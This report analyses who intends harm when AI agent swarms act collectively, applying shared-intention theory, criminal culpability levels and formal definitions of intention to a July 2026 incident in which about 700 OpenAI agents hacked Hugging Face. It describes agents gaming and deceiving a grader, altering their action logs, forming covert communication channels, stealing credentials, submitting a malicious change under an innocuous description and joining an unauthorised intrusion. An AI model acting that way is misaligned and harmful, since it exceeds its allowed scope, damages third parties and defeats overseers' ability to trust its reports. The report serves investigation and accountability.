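# Who intends the outcome when an AI swarm acts collectively: shared intention, group agency and responsibility

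## What has to be decided, and the terms for deciding it

An AI agent is a program that acts on its own, observes the results and uses them to choose its next step. Today it is usually a large language model that can use software tools. Companies run thousands of these agents, and agents that can communicate with one another sometimes begin to work together without anyone having planned it. If they cause harm, the usual way to assign blame is to look for whoever intended it, but there may be no one to find.

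In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had set up the agents to work separately. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

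When an AI swarm causes harm that nobody ordered, an investigator, regulator or judge still has to decide who intended it and who is responsible. They may find that a single agent intended the harm, that several agents intended it together, or that the swarm as a whole was an agent in its own right. They may also find that the people who built and ran the agents should answer for it, or that nobody can. These findings have different consequences, and all of them depend on words that people use loosely.

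### What makes a group of agents a swarm

The word "swarm" comes from the study of animals. Starlings turn together in flight and ants find short routes to food without any one animal directing the rest, and engineers have long copied this behaviour. In Boids, a computer model of a flock, each simulated bird keeps clear of its neighbours, moves toward their average position and matches their average velocity. In ant colony optimization, a search method, each simulated ant marks its path with a trace that fades over time, and later ants tend to choose short, strongly marked paths. In both cases, the rules for individuals do not specify the order that appears in the group.

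Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a swarm. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) compared published definitions and drew up a checklist of six conditions: more than one agent, agents of a similar kind, a group behaviour that an observer can recognise, agents that sense and act for themselves, interaction among them, and no leader or outside control. A flock of starlings meets all six. The 75,000 rubber ducks in an annual Chicago river race look like a flock but fail because they do not act. Engineers tend to call a drone light show a swarm, and biologists do not. It also fails the checklist, because the drones do not act for themselves and are controlled from outside.

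Language-model agents don't fit this picture well. Unlike ants, which leave chemical traces, they can tell one another what they have found, what they want and why, and they can know the group's goal. Vega and Nowzari don't call a system a "swarm" if its members know the group's goal and cooperate toward it. That makes sense for engineers who want to separate two ways of designing robots, but it would be a mistake for questions of intent, because it would settle by definition what an investigator has to find out. It is better to define a swarm more widely, as many AI agents that affect one another and together produce an outcome, with no one in command of them all.

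In this report, a member of a swarm is one running instance of a model. Two copies of the same model, each with its own task and its own record of reasoning, are two members. The definition is needed because "agent" can also refer to part of an individual. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) rebuilt Boids with a language model and gave each of the three rules its own prompt, so three "agents" made up a single bird.

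The condition about command matters most for intent. Google's *Swarm*, a feature of its Antigravity coding product, runs a team of named agents that split a task, coordinate on a shared message board and have a verifier check their work. Despite its name, the obvious place to start when asking who intended the result is the person who set the task. Without such a person, that starting point is missing. Command comes in degrees, however. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent on the message board sent about a tenth of all the work assignments during its active periods. That gave it considerable influence, but well short of command over everyone.

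Some writers replace the word "swarm" or narrow it. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, suggests that rogue agents may be forming tribes rather than swarms. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, use "unruly swarms" for populations whose behaviour nobody can predict by aligning the agents one at a time. "Tribe" implies a "we", and whether the agents were one is part of the dispute. OpenAI found that the agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", but this is evidence only about how they saw themselves.

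### Intent, responsibility and liability

Intent concerns what an actor was trying to do. Moral responsibility concerns whether the actor deserves blame or credit for what happened. Legal liability concerns what a legal system will impose, such as damages, an order to stop, a fine or prison. People often infer one from another, and ordinary cases show why they should not. A bank clerk who opens the vault with a gun at her head opens it intentionally, but hardly anyone would blame her. A driver who reads his messages and hits a cyclist intended no harm but still deserves blame. A dairy that sells contaminated milk may have to pay under a statute that applies whether or not it knew about the contamination.

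*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) draws a similar line between moral and legal agency. On this Kantian view, morality concerns an agent's inner motives, while law concerns the outward dealings between parties. A corporation can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name without a court having to decide whether it has an inner life. A child has legal rights but generally cannot make contracts or answer for its acts as an adult can. Fourie argues that lawmakers could therefore consider some legal standing for an AI system without first concluding that it is a moral agent.

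Confusing the terms leads to two bad arguments about swarms. One is that no person is to blame for the attack because no person intended it. The other is that the company must have intended the attack because it has to pay.

### Intending a result and foreseeing it

An intention is a commitment to a goal or plan that guides what an agent does, while foreseeing a result is only expecting it. A dentist who drills a tooth foresees pain but does not intend it. If the patient feels nothing, the dentist does not try again to cause pain, whereas a torturer would.

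Criminal law has a finer scale for the same purpose. Lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The best-known list of such states in the United States is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, published in 1962. The list has four levels, illustrated here by a single harm, the loss of a hospital's only copy of its patient records.

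| State of mind | What the Code requires as to a result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | A technician wipes a disk in order to destroy the records |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | He only wants the disk space, but he knows that the records are on the disk and that wiping it will destroy them |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act | He knows that the disk may well hold the records and wipes it without looking |
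| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not, a gross departure from reasonable care | The thought never occurs to him, although the disk has the hospital's name on it |

The American Law Institute wrote the scale as a template for legislatures. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the aim was to get rid of words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* enacts the template with "intentionally" in place of "purposely", two words the Code treats as equivalent. In this strict sense, the technician who only wanted the disk space did not intend to destroy the records, though many people would say in conversation that he did.

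Two further rules bear on swarms. Proof of a higher mental state also satisfies a lower requirement, so if a crime requires only recklessness, a prosecutor can meet that requirement by showing purpose or knowledge. The Code also applies the test separately to each material element of a crime, such as the conduct and its result. If an agent breaks into a server to learn how someone will score its test, it breaks in on purpose, but it may have only foreseen the damage to the server's owner, or never considered it. Asking who intended the harm therefore requires specifying which harm.

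The Code refers to a "conscious object", and it is far from obvious that a language model has one. The definition of intention as a commitment that guides action does not require consciousness, so an investigator using it can at least look for intention in an agent's plans and conduct.

### Two people and a table

Ruth and Sam are carrying a table through a doorway. Ruth walks backward, and when Sam warns her about the step, she slows down and he slows with her. Two guests then leave by the same door, each carrying a chair and taking care not to bump into the other. The guests coordinate, but each is on a private errand, while Ruth and Sam intend to move the table together. Philosophers call Ruth and Sam's state shared intention, whichever theory turns out to explain it. Knowing each other's plans is not enough for shared intention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's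 *Collective Intentionality* (2013), two people each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, and each may know of the other's plan, without intending to go together.

A group agent is a group that itself has goals and representations of the world, and acts on them. Christian List and Philip Pettit are the best-known defenders of the idea. Ruth and Sam do not become a group agent just by sharing an intention, but the removal firm that employs them might be one. It keeps records of which houses it has to clear, and it goes on pursuing its aims when the whole crew changes. The members of a group agent need not care about its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a graduate student whose research the United States funds in order to win the space race. The student wants only a career and a way to pay the mortgage. Shared intention and group agency can occur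 without each other, so an investigator has to test for them separately.

A reductive account explains shared intention entirely in terms of the members' individual intentions, beliefs and relations. Suppose Ruth and Sam intend to carry a table together. On a reductive account, this means that each intends that the two of them carry it, and each intends to fit in with the other's movements. It also means that these intentions are common knowledge between them, so each knows about them, knows that the other knows, and so on. Michael Bratman has worked out the most influential version. Shared intention is still real on this account, just as a traffic jam is real although it consists only of cars and their relations to one another.

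On a non-reductive account, such a list leaves something out however long it is, though theorists disagree about what. For John Searle, it is a special kind of intention, "we intend", which exists in each person's head but can't be built out of "I intend". For Margaret Gilbert, it is a joint commitment that Ruth and Sam make together and neither can cancel alone, so Sam has a right to complain if Ruth puts down her end and walks off. Searle's position shows that someone can reject reduction without believing in group minds.

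Most participants in the dispute accept some version of both the claim that a collective intention is more than a sum of individual intentions and the claim that every intention a person has is that person's own. The dispute lasts because these claims are in tension. Theories differ in how they adjust the claims to make them consistent, and the choice of theory affects what evidence an investigator would want. To apply a reductive test, an investigator needs to know what each agent planned and what it knew about the others' plans. To apply a test based on Gilbert's theory, the investigator also needs to know whether the agents treated one another as bound.

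### The order of the questions

These terms suggest an order of inquiry, in which each answer changes what is left to ask.

1. What did the agents do, and did they affect one another? If they did not, there was no swarm, and the investigator has a pile of separate cases to judge one by one. If they did but somebody commanded them all, attention turns to the commander. Only influence without overall command leads on to the harder questions.

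2. Did any single agent intend the harm? If so, the investigator can name that agent but still has to explain the conduct of the others, who may have been willing partners, reckless helpers or dupes. If no agent had the whole harm as its own plan, many agents may still have intended to play a part in a common one.

3. Did the agents intend it together? The reductive test comes first, since it needs nothing beyond individual states of mind and the relations between them. If the agents pass, the harm is something they did jointly, and an agent that merely passed on a password may belong among those who did it. If they fail, a non-reductive test can still look for a "we" that the reductive one missed. Should that fail too, the agents may resemble polluters. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, people who each pursue their own projects bring about severe environmental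 damage that none of them intends.

4. Was the swarm itself an agent? This stays open whatever the members intended, as the student and the space race make plain. If it was, the harm could be intentional even though no member intended it. If it was not, the only candidates left are the members and the people behind them.

5. Who is responsible if nobody intended the outcome? Here the inquiry turns to developers, operators and supervisors, to the risks they ignored and those they should have noticed. (It does so after a yes to the earlier questions as well, if the party that intended the harm is a program nobody can sensibly blame.) Where a person or company fell short, it answers for recklessness or negligence and not for intent. Where no one meets the conditions for bearing responsibility, although someone seemingly ought to, there is a responsibility gap. *Operational Agency* (2026) raises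 this possibility for platforms on which an agent picks up strategies from thousands of others, each with its own developer and user. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further and proves, within a formal model, that above a certain threshold of autonomy there need not be any identifiable agent with enough involvement and knowledge to bear responsibility.

6. What can the law do with the answer? A crime that requires purpose needs a party that had the purpose and that the law recognises as a person. In the *Model Penal Code* this means a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association, so proof that a program intended a break-in does not by itself supply a defendant. Other rules require only recklessness or negligence, and some require no mental state at all. A case under those rules can go ahead against a company even if the answer to every question about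 the agents' intent was no.

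## Establishing what the agents did: the Hugging Face incident

We need to know what the agents did in July 2026 before we can say what they intended. The evidence is unusually rich because the agents wrote out much of their reasoning as they worked and outside researchers could search nearly all of it. But it also has unusual faults: OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, supplied the records and set the terms of access; AI models did most of the analysis; and some of the agents had tampered with their own logs.

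### The facts to collect

A finding about intent depends on five kinds of fact.

| Fact to establish | What turns on it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Who communicated with whom | Only agents in contact can have made a plan together | Messages, matched to the runs that wrote and read them |
| What each agent knew, and when | Findings of knowledge or recklessness depend on what an agent was aware of, and so do reductive tests of shared intention | Each agent's reasoning and the messages it had opened |
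| Who assigned work, and who took it on | Assignments show whether any agent was in command | Assignments, and what the recipients did next |
| Who refused, held back or raised an alarm | A refusal is evidence that agents could see the problem and had another course open to them | Reasoning, and breaks in an agent's activity |
| What people told each agent to do | An order to attack points to whoever gave it, while a rule against the conduct makes it the agent's own departure | Prompts, test settings and training history |

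The timing of the agents' actions matters as much as the content of their messages. A message on a board proves that some agent posted it, but not that any other agent read it. An agent that arrived on the fourth day cannot have helped form a plan on the first.

### How the investigators worked

Wijk and colleagues had both the agents' messages and their reasoning. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026 and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

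The agents had left about 1.2 million entries on their main message board, most of them pieces of files they had split up to share. The investigators identified roughly 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files. They also used about 1,300 transcripts, each the log of one run. A transcript contains the agent's commands, the results that came back and the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while it works out what to do. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

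At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To measure how much was missing, they took random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Most of the agents that had written about the attack were missing. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30%. On the third visit, it gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the main board. They could then trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and believed they had the author of six more. Anyone who receives evidence from the party under investigation can use the same test, checking one record against another to find gaps.

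The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, including the 700 or so that joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never used the board. An AI model produced the figure of 700 by searching the transcripts for attacks on Hugging Face and for steps that clearly served one, such as looking online for exposed login details. The figure therefore includes agents that only looked for a way in, as well as those that broke into servers.

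### What OpenAI had told the agents to do

All or nearly all of the agents in the attack were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In each task, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a target program. OpenAI's instructions limited the agent to one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the instructions ruled out the kind of shortcut they were looking for.

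ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the target cannot be broken through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198.

The agents received requests and assignments from one another on the board, and Wijk and colleagues note that they may have taken these for instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool in some settings. In a review after the incident, it found that some agents had also learned during training to improvise communication channels when that tool was switched off, and that the training had reinforced the habit. An agent that carried out a peer's assignment may therefore have adopted the peer's plan as its own, or it may have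 treated the message much like an order from a user. The investigators could not determine which, because the effects of training were outside the scope of their investigation.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a single model that OpenAI had built for internal research and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The investigators call it HPIM, short for "highly persistent internal model". The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

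Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so similar conduct is weak evidence of agreement. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board. About five hours later another agent did the same, and the investigators believe it had the idea independently. They could show that the idea had spread only in a later case, where an agent inspected an existing mailbox and copied it. Hundreds of agents could likewise attack the same target because each had separately reached the same conclusion. In the attack on Hugging Face, however, the timing suggests that the agents communicated, because they switched to it in large numbers after one of them had posted a working method on the board.

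### From a request for help to an attack

Agents had been using boards like this one for weeks. OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked other agents for a missing file through an internal service that supplied software. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert traced it to agents using the service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents' traffic knocked the service out on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed its tests on 7 July.

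By the next afternoon, agents had found a new way to leave messages. That night, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task decided the task was impossible and posted a request for help where many other agents came across it. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one of them reasoned. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages there.

For the next two days the agents mostly worked on ways to cheat the test. Early on they had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI was not running that check, and later said the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

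The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find material that would reveal how the grader worked. On the morning of 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private information. Another agent repeated this and posted the method, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and the agents spread from there through the company's systems. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached five customer datasets that appeared related to benchmark material, according to Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

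Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including JAN183411, stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators' AI analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators were no longer active. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about activity inside its network.

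### Who assigned the work, and who refused

One newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining computing allowance. It took over its predecessor's notes on 9 July, then divided the work of deceiving the grader among other agents, which often passed parts of that work on. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer. Its share of assignments fell from around 20% on the first day to around 5% on 11 July.

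By then other agents were running the attack on Hugging Face. JAN183411 and an agent called LILY were among those that assigned the others to separate "lanes" of the intrusion. Elsewhere on the board, recruiters sought out agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. The agents also had conventions for pausing or vetoing one another's work, but followed them unevenly. An investigator looking for a ringleader therefore has to treat the cheating and the attack separately, because the agent that did most to organise the cheating had a much smaller part in organising the attack.

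Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it, some perhaps only briefly. The 700 participants were a little under 60% of all 1,200 agents that used the board at any time, but that total includes agents whose runs had ended before the attack. Neither figure shows how many agents refused, since an agent can stay out because it is busy with something else. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part at all because it had concluded that another agent was acting maliciously. Many more noticed that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway.

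A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others reasoned that they had nobody to report to, though they did not look for a way to report. Their silence is weaker evidence that they wanted to hide the attack than it would be for an employee who could easily tell a manager.

### Where the record can mislead

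OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with the investigators. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period as 7 to 13 July, which is close to the period the transcripts covered, since virtually all of them dated from 7 July or later. The terms did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or what else the agents might have been willing to do.

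Leaving out the training matters most for intent. An investigator with only the July transcripts could easily conclude that a few stuck agents invented the message board on 8 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that rebuilt the board were instances of a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. They may have learned the practice well before they had any reason to attack anyone. The investigators could not test this by rerunning the main model under different instructions, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

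OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. Paraphrase is a particular problem for judging intent, because a summary can easily turn "I could" into "I will", or the reverse. OpenAI's technical report is even harder to check because, as the review *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains, it contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models.

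The two reports also disagree about why the agents broke in. OpenAI describes agents that were looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to understand the grader. Neither describes harm to Hugging Face as the goal. The reports differ too on the number of exposed credentials, which is 14 in OpenAI's account of 10 July and two in the investigators'. The purpose of the break-in matters more to intent than the number of credentials, and the investigators' account of that purpose is easier to check because they quote the agents.

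The investigators had too much material to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, such as missing a large amount of data for a chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocuous description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another copy of the model review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. One of its reasons was that the other agents on the board had approved the change, even though their approval was evidence of a common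 plan.

The evidence on motive has the same weakness. An AI model labelled 100 agents' reasons for joining the attack, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. They did not notice the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught it.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, the agent had altered the log of its actions. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, never a person. But the investigators' search was more likely to find clumsy alterations than skilful ones, and it missed one by PHASEONE10841. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, while Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though these may be different logs. A separate search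 found no agent that had doctored its chain of thought to deceive the grader, so the reasoning is somewhat safer evidence than the recorded actions.

Even an unaltered transcript can mislead about what an agent knew. The agents' virtual computers sometimes reset, which wiped recent activity from the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier point. One agent later found messages on the board that it had written but could not remember sending. Names were also unreliable, since any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. The investigators dealt with this by tracing messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

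### The dispute over independence

Critics of the terms objected that the team was too small and its questions too narrow, especially since the agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems before and after the attack on Hugging Face. Some refused to call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could delete passages and would decide whether outsiders saw the next incident.

Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims. They also describe OpenAI as very forthcoming, and the company did invite them back twice and supply more data. The third visit offers evidence for both sides. The investigators learned only then that agents had succeeded in altering transcripts, which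 the access OpenAI first offered would not have revealed, but OpenAI did arrange that visit.

Their concession helps in weighing the report. Investigators under that kind of pressure are more likely to soften or omit findings than to invent misconduct, and the AI model they relied on also tended to excuse the agents. Findings against OpenAI or its agents therefore deserve more trust than the absence of such findings.

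Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, according to Dubach. Investigators can compare this record, which OpenAI does not control, with the transcripts to confirm what the agents did to Hugging Face, even where OpenAI's logs are incomplete or altered. They still need the agents' reasoning to find out what any agent was trying to achieve.

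## Testing whether any single agent intended the harm

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. To find out whether any one of them intended the harm, an investigator has to decide what counts as one agent, and then needs a test of intention that works on a program.

### One agent or 700

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the new AI agents as large general-purpose models with added software for reasoning, memory and using tools. "The agent" could therefore mean the model, the model with its tools and prompt, or a single run. If the model is the agent, only two agents could have intended the harm, HPIM and GPT-5.6 Sol, and HPIM carried out nearly all of the attack. If each run is an agent, there are about 700. If the agent is the model with its tools and prompt, runs with the same task would count as one agent, so the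 number is between two and 700.

*The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including the instance, the model and the persona (the character a model takes on). The right choice therefore depends on why we are counting agents. Intentions guide conduct, and the runs behaved differently. One agent refused to join the attack because it judged the attack malicious. Whichever of the two models it was running on, other copies of that model joined. If each model counted as one agent, the same agent would have both refused and taken part.

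Copies also treated one another as separate parties. Agents with the same task called each other "exact duplicates", but they still introduced themselves, asked for notes and offered help. When one agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, it asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea.

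The boundaries of a run are also blurred, since it can move between machines and lose part of its memory. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of memory, not to a model in the abstract or to a piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting although no single machine has to hold it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that such a thread makes a lasting conversation partner. An investigator can mostly set that dispute aside, but should note that if a reset wiped a plan from an agent's memory, the agent no longer had that plan, even if its old messages were still on the board.

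The model's training does help to explain why so many runs formed similar intentions, but a disposition to form certain plans is not itself a plan. (Whether conspiracy law should count copies as separate parties is a different question.)

### Three definitions of intention

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, a 1990 paper in computer science, define intention by what it takes to give it up. An agent has a persistent goal if

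1. it wants something to be true later,
2. it believes that this is not true now, and
3. it will not drop the goal until it believes that it has achieved it or never can.

To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of doing it knowingly, which excludes doing it by accident. The agent may drop the goal if it becomes impossible, or if the agent had it for a particular reason that no longer holds. Someone who intends to catch a train to a meeting looks for another route when the road is closed, but gives up if the train has left or the meeting is cancelled.

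*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* draws on three roles that Michael Bratman gave to intentions. An agent with an intention plans how to carry it out, rules out options that conflict with it, and checks whether its attempts have worked, trying again if they fail. A transcript can contain evidence of all three.

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done, they assume that it maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. Under their exact definition, an agent intends to bring about a particular outcome if it acts in order to influence which outcome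 occurs, the outcome is possible given how it acts, and no other possible outcome would be better for it.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in the last condition. They imagine a video app whose algorithm maximises the time its user spends watching. The algorithm scores highest when the user falls asleep with the app on, but it cannot make this happen. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the viewing only in cases where the user is asleep, because that is the best outcome, and does not intend the viewing that it actually brings about.

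In their own definition, Ward and colleagues compare the agent's action with an alternative. Suppose an agent takes action *a*, and outcome *o* follows. The agent intended *o* if some alternative *a′* would have been at least as good for it, had *o* been certain to follow from *a′* too. For example, a person who waters her plants so that they grow would not water them if they were going to grow anyway.

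Since agents often act for several reasons at once, the full definition applies to a set of outcomes, *Y*. The agent intended everything in *Y* if

expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *a′* with *Y* fixed as *a* would have made it,

and if this stops being true when any outcome is taken out of *Y*. The last condition keeps side effects out of the set. The definition also limits each outcome to the circumstances in which the agent meant to cause it, so the app's algorithm does not intend the viewing that happens while the user is asleep.

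### Separating an intended result from a side effect

Suppose an agent can break into a company's servers or stay out and work on its task. The numbers here are invented. Breaking in would show the agent how its test is graded, which it values at 10, but would take effort, which it values at −2. It would also knock out the company's service for a day. The agent knows this and doesn't care, so it values the outage at 0. It values staying out at 1.

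| Case | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| It breaks in | 10 − 2 + 0 = 8 |
| It stays out | 1 |
| It stays out but learns how the grading works anyway | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| It stays out but the outage happens anyway | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| It stays out but someone gives it access to the servers | 1 + 10 = 11 |

If the agent were guaranteed the grading information, staying out of the servers would be better for it than breaking in, so it intended to learn how the grading works. It also intended to get into the servers, as a means to that end. But if the outage were guaranteed instead, the agent would have no reason to stay out, so it foresaw the outage without intending it. The *Model Penal Code* classes this as knowledge, not purpose.

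Now suppose the agent has a grudge against the company and the outage is worth 4 to it. Breaking in is then worth 12. The agent would still break in if it could get only the information (11) or only the outage (5) by staying out, but not if it could get both (15), so it intends both. If the outage were worth only 2, getting the information would be enough to keep the agent out, so it would welcome the outage but not intend it.

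### The agents that joined and the one that refused

The result depends on which harm the investigator means. Many agents clearly intended to get into Hugging Face's systems without permission. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", one reasoned. Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to look for such awareness in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts. They found that agents often recognised that the conduct was outside the intended scope, and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

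These agents meet Cohen and Levesque's conditions. When Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server, agents looked for ways around the block. The newcomer that had organised much of the cheating apparently even dropped the goal for the reason the definition allows. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to break, and it seemed to lose interest when the agents it sent to check found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

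Ward and colleagues' definition requires knowing what the agents wanted from the break-in. In the AI-labelled sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 showed interest in the grader or its code. This was the main motive for about 60, while roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. An agent that already had the grader's code would have had much less reason to attack, which suggests that most of them intended the break-in as a means. But 44 of the 100 were also labelled as exploring opportunistically, and many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful. It is hard to say what guarantee would have kept such an agent out.

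An investigator could give agents the grader's code and see whether they still attack. HPIM is no longer available, but the investigator could try this with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence that any agent intended to damage Hugging Face is much weaker. One agent found that it had a key that could restart or delete machines the company was using. It decided against both because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. That is good evidence that it intended the access but not the destruction.

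The record also doesn't show that any agent planned the whole attack from the start. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the message board, noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained other agents' attempts at a similar test. It asked on the board whether anyone had login details. Over the next two days, other agents found the login details and then the way in. By then some of them were coordinating the work and may have had most of the later attack in mind. An investigator can say that many agents each intended to break in, but not that any one of them intended everything that followed.

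The agent that refused had seen another agent apparently uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and decided to stay out of it. It had no goal of breaking in, so it did not intend the break-in under any of the tests. Its refusal also shows that recognising the attack as wrong could change what an agent did, which counts against the excuse that the models could not have acted otherwise. But each agent had read different messages, so the refusal doesn't show that every agent would have refused if it had thought a little longer.

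### How far written reasoning is evidence of intent

Most of these findings depend on what the agents wrote in their chains of thought. An agent writes its chain of thought before it acts, so it is more like a suspect's private notes than his later explanation. The agents also seem to have written without an audience in mind. One wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" At least 20% of them showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but they did not tamper with their reasoning.

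Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. If a company rewarded models for innocent-sounding reasoning, their reasoning would be much weaker evidence.

However, a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and looked at cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Such omissions may have been less common in the Hugging Face case, because a days-long attack is harder to plan without writing about it than a hint is to use. Still, the experiment gives a reason to treat the absence of a motive from a transcript as weak evidence that the agent lacked it, even though a plan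 that an agent wrote down and then carried out is strong evidence of intent. The figure of 21 agents in 100 that joined to help their peers could therefore be too low.

A written plan also needs to be compared with what the agent did. One agent had promised to help the others by running an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task. It tried to delay, another agent pressed it to keep its word, and it eventually wrote, "We'll honor." The investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment. It may have formed an intention and never acted on it, or the sentence may have meant less than it seems to.

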